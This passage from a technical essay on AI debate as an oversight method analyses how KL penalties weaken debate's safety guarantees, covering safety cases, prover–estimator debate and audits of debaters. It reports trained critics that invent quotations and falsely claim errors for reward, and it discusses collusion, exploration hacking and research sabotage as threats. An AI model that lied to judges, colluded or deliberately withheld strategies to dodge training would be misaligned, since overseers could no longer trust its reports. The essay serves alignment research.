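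Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Yet accuracy was still higher with a critic than without one. Adding a rebuttal improved it further, almost to the level of the two-turn debates with the normal judge. (With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.)

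The researchers also prompted both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, but the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that weren't there. The judge became less reliable than in debates without these prompts, though the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. Prompting the critic to be honest also had little lasting effect. When told to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because attacking them earned more reward.

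Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The critic's lies then matter only if they reduce the advantage of correct answers. But if a judge will use the whole debate after training to decide whether to trust an answer, the judge's verdicts must stay reliable too.

### Why freeing the critic has had different effects

The experiments changed the critic's freedom in different ways.

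| Experiment | Critic | Effect on the proposer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment | Best of 10 drafts instead of 1 | No clear change |
| Kenton and colleagues | Trained, with no word limit | Collapsed |
| Kenton and colleagues | Trained, with a limit of 50 to 150 words | Higher peak than with no critic, and no later decline |
| Kenton and colleagues | Frozen while the proposer trains | Similar to having no critic, or worse |
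| Concurrent experiment on MATH | Trained, with up to 768 tokens per message | Kept rising while the judge rejected more correct answers |

The frozen-critic result seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results, since a critic with no optimisation worked well there. A likely reason is a difference in how far the proposer could move from its reference model. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is a particular wrong answer that the critic always misses. A proposer that chooses from 20 drafts will have that answer available only about 2% of the time, but an unpenalised proposer could learn over a long training run to give it every time. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary critic. The evidence from Kenton and colleagues is thin, though, because their frozen-critic runs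 were preliminary and the frozen critic may have been a poor one.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain capability level. Claude Opus 4.5 met this condition when judging debates by Claude Opus 4.6. Kenton and colleagues summarise the work as showing that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A freer critic is therefore most likely to help if the judge can follow a good objection but wouldn't have thought of it. The Qwen judge in the MATH experiment was nearly perfect at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

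A proposer that is already right most of the time also gives the critic more reason to mislead. If 90% of proposals are correct, a critic that makes only sound objections can win at most 10% of debates, compared with up to 50% when half the proposals are correct. Most of its other possible wins must then come from attacking correct answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and suggest that this is why the experimenters restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own proposer started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 66%, so its critic had more real errors to find.

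## What unequal penalties do to the guarantees claimed for debate

The theorems behind debate apply to debaters that play optimally or nearly so, and none includes a KL penalty. Training with a penalty converges to different policies. The guarantees can still hold in a weaker form that allows for each debater's penalty and covers only some opponents. That form depends on whether debates continue after training.

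### Debate as a training method and debate at deployment

A developer can train a proposer through debate, then discard the critic and use only the proposer's answers. There are no debates after training, so a less constrained opponent can't exploit the proposer then. Unequal penalties matter only through the training signal, by changing how much more often correct answers win than wrong ones.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) propose that models keep debating after training without human judges, and that users trust the proposer's answer unless the critic points out a flaw. If a KL penalty discourages the critic from raising a rare objection, users will trust the wrong answers that objection would have exposed. An opponent supplied by someone else may also be less constrained than the one the honest debater trained against.

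Repeating the debate doesn't necessarily help, because it amplifies any advantage an answer already has, including a wrong answer's. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests debating an important document several times and using it only if it passes every time. In the earlier example of an anchored critic, a correct answer wins 60% of debates, while a wrong one wins 68% when λ_C = 0.3. If the debates are independent, the correct answer passes five in a row 8% of the time and the wrong one 14%. At λ_C = 0.1, however, the wrong answer passes all five only about once in 27,000 attempts.

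### Four claims in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each run, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages research by producing false results. The sketch depends on four claims. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong version of the safety case.

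The first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A KL penalty on either side can make this false even when training appears to have finished. Buhl and colleagues suggest two checks for evidence of convergence: that further training brings diminishing returns and that outputs look reasonable. A regularised equilibrium can pass both, as in the attack game with both penalty strengths at 0.1, where an unpenalised opponent could still cut the honest debater's win rate from 84% to 21%.

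The next claim is that good play implies honesty, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers. At any approximate global equilibrium, the system should be wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Penalties don't make this claim about the game false, but they can produce a policy that isn't at such an equilibrium, so the claim doesn't apply to it. The claim also requires that human judgments have no large systematic errors. A freer opponent makes training more likely to find the attacks an honest debater must learn to answer, but it also searches harder for the judge's errors. Removing the opponent's penalty can therefore strengthen the first claim while making this one's requirement on human judgments harder to meet.

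The third claim is that the error rate will not drift upwards during deployment. Buhl and colleagues would debate every answer and action and keep retraining the models on the results. In the attack game, an opponent suddenly freed from its KL penalty would win 63 more debates in every hundred until the honest debater's next update. Retraining against it could bring the honest debater back to a 68% win rate. But if the developer's own critic keeps the same heavy penalty, online training will hold the critic at the same poor level, so the error rate will not improve, even if it may not drift upwards.

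Last, the company must be able to tolerate the remaining errors, because sabotage would take many bad actions. Unequal penalties can concentrate errors in particular runs, though they don't change how much damage each action can do. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, the agent errs on 1% of them on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad ones. If errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million would have 30 bad actions. But if the critic has a blind spot for one kind of task, the agent might err on 10% of its actions in one run out of ten and never in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but a tenth of the runs contain about 100 bad actions.

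### The exploration guarantee

To support the first claim, Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not missing out on high reward from strategies they haven't tried. They are particularly concerned about exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic colluding with the proposer might ignore a flaw.

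In the discussion below UK AISI's post of the safety case, one of its authors explains how the guarantee would help. A critic that deliberately ignores a flaw could get a higher reward by pointing it out, so evidence that no such gains remain is evidence against collusion. A KL penalty can outweigh this gain. If the critic's reference finds a flaw 2% of the time, always pointing it out incurs a penalty of 3.9 at λ_C = 1, far more than the 0.7 the critic would gain in win rate. Training then rewards the critic for staying silent, and a developer can't tell this silence from collusion by looking at the penalised score.

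One test Buhl and colleagues propose for exploration hacking is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence against exploration hacking. A KL penalty can spoil this test, because further training under the same penalty won't improve a critic that already plays its best penalised reply. The proposer's reward then stays high whether the critic fails to find a strong attack on an honest answer or fails to expose a lie.

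Another proposal is to draw many outputs from a trusted model and use the best one to estimate how much reward the debaters could be missing. This avoids the penalty, but the outputs will seldom include an attack that the trusted model rarely makes.

A commenter on the post argues that a fully general exploration guarantee would be nearly as hard to achieve as alignment itself, since it would have to show that a model was not withholding anything a judge could verify, even an arbitrary password. The same commenter expects that more reinforcement learning will always improve the debaters, so a developer would need to know how much improvement is enough. A KL penalty makes training level off sooner, but this doesn't show that the debaters have improved enough, because the penalty may have stopped their improvement while much better play was still available.

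### An honest strategy that exists but is hard to learn

The guarantee for doubly-efficient debate is strong because it covers any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. In one version, the proposer writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic identifies one step as wrong, and a human checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes. The honest debater wins every debate if human judgments are consistent. If the judgments vary at random, it wins at least 60% of the time, provided small changes in them don't greatly affect the conclusion.

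A less constrained opponent at deployment cannot exploit a debater that plays this strategy. But the theorem proves only that the strategy exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the result should be an honest model "if training succeeds", and a KL penalty can prevent training from succeeding.

Suppose an honest proposer has to write 1,000 steps, its reference policy gets each one right 99% of the time, and the critic finds any mistake. The reference policy writes a flawless argument about once in 23,000 attempts, so always writing one requires a KL divergence of 10 nats from it. By the best-reply formula, a proposer with λ_P = 0.05 would almost always be flawless. At λ_P = 0.1 it would be flawless 49% of the time, and at 0.2 only 0.6%. The theorem's honest strategy wins every debate at all three values, but the penalised proposer learns it only at λ_P = 0.05.

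### Obfuscated arguments and prover–estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument short enough to write out in full. Recursive debate avoids this requirement by splitting a claim into smaller ones and following only one of them, as in the prime-counting example. But a liar can split a false claim so that neither debater can find the false part, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

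For example, a liar might argue that a huge composite number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and asserting that each range contains none. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is composite, but perhaps neither can find a factor. The honest debater then knows that at least one of the assertions is false but can't say which. Removing its KL penalty would not help, because it would still lack the computing power to find a factor.

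*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task to address this problem. A prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and argues about that subclaim in the next round. The prover gains only if it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error, and human judgment settles the last round.

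Suppose a false conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false. An honest estimator that can't tell which can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't tell either, so it can't profit by challenging these estimates. But if a KL penalty held the estimator to a reference that gives each subclaim an independent 99% chance of being true, the estimator would give the conclusion about a 90% chance of being true. The prover would then usually be rewarded as if its answer were correct.

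The main equilibrium theorem makes different assumptions about the two players:

- The prover commits to a policy first, and the estimator then plays a nearly best reply to it. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover.
- The prover can nearly always answer every subclaim in its argument correctly.
- The estimator may use more computation than the prover, though not enormously more.
- The argument is nearly always ρ-stable. If each subclaim's probability of error is at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.

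The theorem requires each player to come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best payoff, where d is the number of levels of subclaims below the original question. The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. Stability matters only for an honest prover's ability to win, since a suitable estimator can defeat false arguments without it. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that broke the proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it.

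A KL penalty can easily exceed the permitted shortfall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, the majority verdict has ρ = 4. If ρ = 4 at every level, d = 3 and the target accuracy is 90%, the permitted shortfall is 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, when payoffs run from −1 to 1. A penalised debater's shortfall can be as large as its penalty strength times the KL divergence of its best reply from the reference. Even at a strength of 0.001, the theorem is sure to apply only if that divergence is at most about 0.08 nats.

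The prover also has little incentive to be correct. In this example, a correct answer earns about 1/256 more reward than a wrong one against a good estimator, because rewards start small and grow in later rounds. With λ_P = 0.015, a penalty that would be weak if the reward were a win-or-lose verdict, a prover whose reference policy is correct half the time would be correct 56% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require lowering λ_P to about 0.0013.

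The proof that a good estimator exists builds one by gradient descent, but each step uses correct answers that nobody could obtain in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train one. For actual training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best reply. A heavy KL penalty on the estimator would undermine this approach, however many updates the estimator received.

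*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Its guarantee holds in the worst case rather than on average and uses a stronger type of equilibrium, based on dominant strategies. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every possible opponent, including the one used in training.

A small change to the attack game shows how a KL penalty can still spoil this. Suppose the refutation wins 91% against a plain argument instead of 85%, so refuting always beats the routine reply. An unpenalised honest debater would then always refute and guarantee itself an 80% win rate, even if its training opponent had a penalty strength of 0.1. But with λ_H = 0.1 as well, the honest debater would refute only 2% of the time and guarantee itself only 21%, because against an opponent that rarely attacks, refuting gains too little to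 outweigh the penalty.

### A first test with reinforcement learning

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover–estimator debate on questions about long passages. Both debaters started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned directly from those judgments, with a penalty for the squared error of its probabilities. The prover learned by GRPO with a KL penalty towards the original model.

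Neither debater improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one iteration to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear progress. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original question and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%.

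This may be the closest published case of a KL penalty on only one debater, since Guan and Hou describe no penalty for the estimator. But the difference came from training the two roles by different methods, and there was no unpenalised prover for comparison. A flat KL curve could mean that the penalty was too strong, the reward contained too little information, or training was too short. The last explanation is plausible because the prover was updated only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations would have given it 20 updates.

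Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator or settled into uninformative play, but the flat KL curve suggests that the prover learned almost nothing. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to scale, though they list small models, shallow debates and weak control over the quality of subclaims as limitations. They don't consider the result a refutation of the protocol. They didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it.

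### Restating the guarantee

With unequal penalties, a guarantee needs a separate error term for each debater and a clear statement of which opponents it covers. For debates at deployment, the derivation of the earlier two-term bound also works for an opponent that mixes its moves. If x̂ is the frozen honest policy, x* a maximin policy, v the win rate that x* guarantees and π the new opponent's policy, then

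W(x̂, π) ≥ v − λ_H · [KL(x* ‖ ρ_H) − KL(x̂ ‖ ρ_H)] − λ_O · KL(π ‖ ρ_O).

Here λ_O and ρ_O are still those of the training opponent. A developer could therefore guarantee a result against every opponent within k nats of ρ_O, since the last term is at most λ_O · k for each of them. If training stopped before reaching equilibrium, the developer would also have to subtract the honest debater's remaining shortfall in S(x) − λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H) from the guarantee.

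The attack game with λ_H = 0.1 and λ_O = 0.02 shows how much the class of opponents matters. The honest debater loses 19 points because of its own KL penalty.

| Opponents covered | Win rate the formula guarantees | Lowest actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 nats of the training opponent's reference | 57% | 80% |
| Any mix of the plain argument and the attack | 43% | 63% |
| Opponents with moves the reference never makes | none | depends on the move |

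If the developer will discard the critic, the guarantee should concern the proposer's answers rather than its win rate. Let a be the lowest win rate to which any attack can hold the correct answer, and b the wrong answer's win rate against the best attack on it. Let q be the probability of that best attack under the critic's reference. The formulas for a critic that has read the proposal imply that the proposer will give the correct answer more often than the wrong one if

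a − b > λ_C · ln(1/q) + λ_P · ln[ρ_P(wrong)/ρ_P(correct)].

In the anchored-critic example, a is 60%, b is 10% and q is 2%. If the proposer's reference gives the right and wrong answers equally often, the condition holds for λ_C below about 0.13. This is stricter than necessary, since the true threshold is 0.235. If the reference instead gave the wrong answer nine times as often as the right one and λ_P were 0.2, the proposer's term would take up 44 of the available 50 percentage points, and λ_C would have to be below about 0.015.

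The guarantee also depends on which critics it covers. If the critic could make a spurious attack that held every answer to 10%, a − b would be zero and the condition would fail, even though an intermediate penalty worked fairly well in the earlier example. A developer could restore the guarantee by restricting it to critics that never make this attack, but would then need a way to enforce that restriction.

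### Auditing a frozen debater

A developer can test an honest debater by freezing it and training new opponents against it with progressively weaker KL penalties, ending with no penalty. The judge and questions should stay the same throughout. For each opponent, the developer records the honest debater's win rate and the opponent's KL divergence.

The table shows the results of this audit for two honest debaters from the attack game, both with λ_H = 0.1. One trained against an opponent with a penalty strength of 0.1, and the other against a free opponent. The figures assume that every new opponent finds its best penalised reply.

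| New opponent's penalty strength | First debater: KL used by opponent | First debater: win rate | Second debater: KL used by opponent | Second debater: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 nats | 84% | under 0.01 nats | 86% |
| 0.08 | 2.7 nats | 65% | under 0.01 nats | 86% |
| 0.07 | 5.5 nats | 44% | under 0.01 nats | 86% |
| 0.05 | 9.1 nats | 21% | 0.01 nats | 86% |
| 0.02 | 9.2 nats | 21% | 3.2 nats | 78% |
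| approaching 0 | 9.2 nats | 21% | 9.2 nats | 68% |

The debaters look almost equally strong at first, but weaker penalties reveal a 47-point difference. The KL figures also help in judging which opponents pose a threat, because one that needs 9 nats to win is less likely to appear by accident than one that needs half a nat. A deliberate attacker may find either kind.

An audit can prove that a debater is exploitable by finding one opponent that succeeds, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the debater is safe, because the audit may have missed the best attack. If the opponent's reference policy produces an attack once in ten million samples, a million samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Lowering the KL penalty doesn't help until the attack has been sampled at least once. Caution is also warranted because several defended Go programs withstood existing adversaries and then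 lost to new ones.

The two-term bound gives a lower limit on a debater's guaranteed win rate, which an audit can't. For the second debater the bound is 66%, and the audit found an opponent that held that debater to 68%, so the guaranteed win rate must lie between 66% and 68%. In a real debate, though, nobody can check that training reached the equilibrium the bound depends on, or list all the moves an opponent could make.

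Developers can still make an audit more informative by starting opponents from different models, giving them known attacks to build on, and reporting how many samples each one used. They can also plant a weakness in a copy of the honest debater, such as the tendency Brown, Kirch and colleagues created to accept false health claims, and see whether the audit finds it. If the audit misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

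### Loosening the honest side or restricting the opponent

Weakening the honest debater's penalty could help when it needs a refutation that its reference policy rarely makes, such as the flawless 1,000-step argument. But this helps little if the training opponent's own penalty keeps the attack rare, as in the attack game.

A less constrained honest debater may also learn to exploit the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning through debate can be brittle when the judge's feedback is noisy or a model's assumptions are slightly wrong. In the discussion of UK AISI's post, one commenter doubts that two superhuman debaters would explain subtle truths to the judge, and expects them to compete at manipulation instead. An author shares some of this uncertainty but thinks recursive debate makes honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single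 inconsistency.

Restricting the opponent addresses judge hacking more directly, and the word limit that Kenton and colleagues placed on their critic is the best evidence that this can work. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds that setting debaters against each other can be worse than having them cooperate. That gives some support to limiting how adversarial they are, although a restricted opponent still competes with the other debater.

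The better choice depends partly on whether a good honest reply exists, as it does in the attack game. If the judge were instead so easily fooled that even the refutation won only 25% of the time against the attack, complete freedom would guarantee the honest debater only a 25% win rate. If the developer could keep the opponent within 0.6 nats of its reference, the opponent would attack in about 10% of debates, and the routine reply would win 83% overall. This constraint only works if the developer also controls the opponent after training, and the opponent could still save its attacks for the most important questions.

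A developer also can't always tell which debater should get the weaker penalty, because the critic argues the honest side only when the proposed answer is wrong. On training questions with known answers, a developer could apply the penalty only when the critic attacks a correct answer. But nobody knows in advance which answers are correct on the questions for which people need debate.
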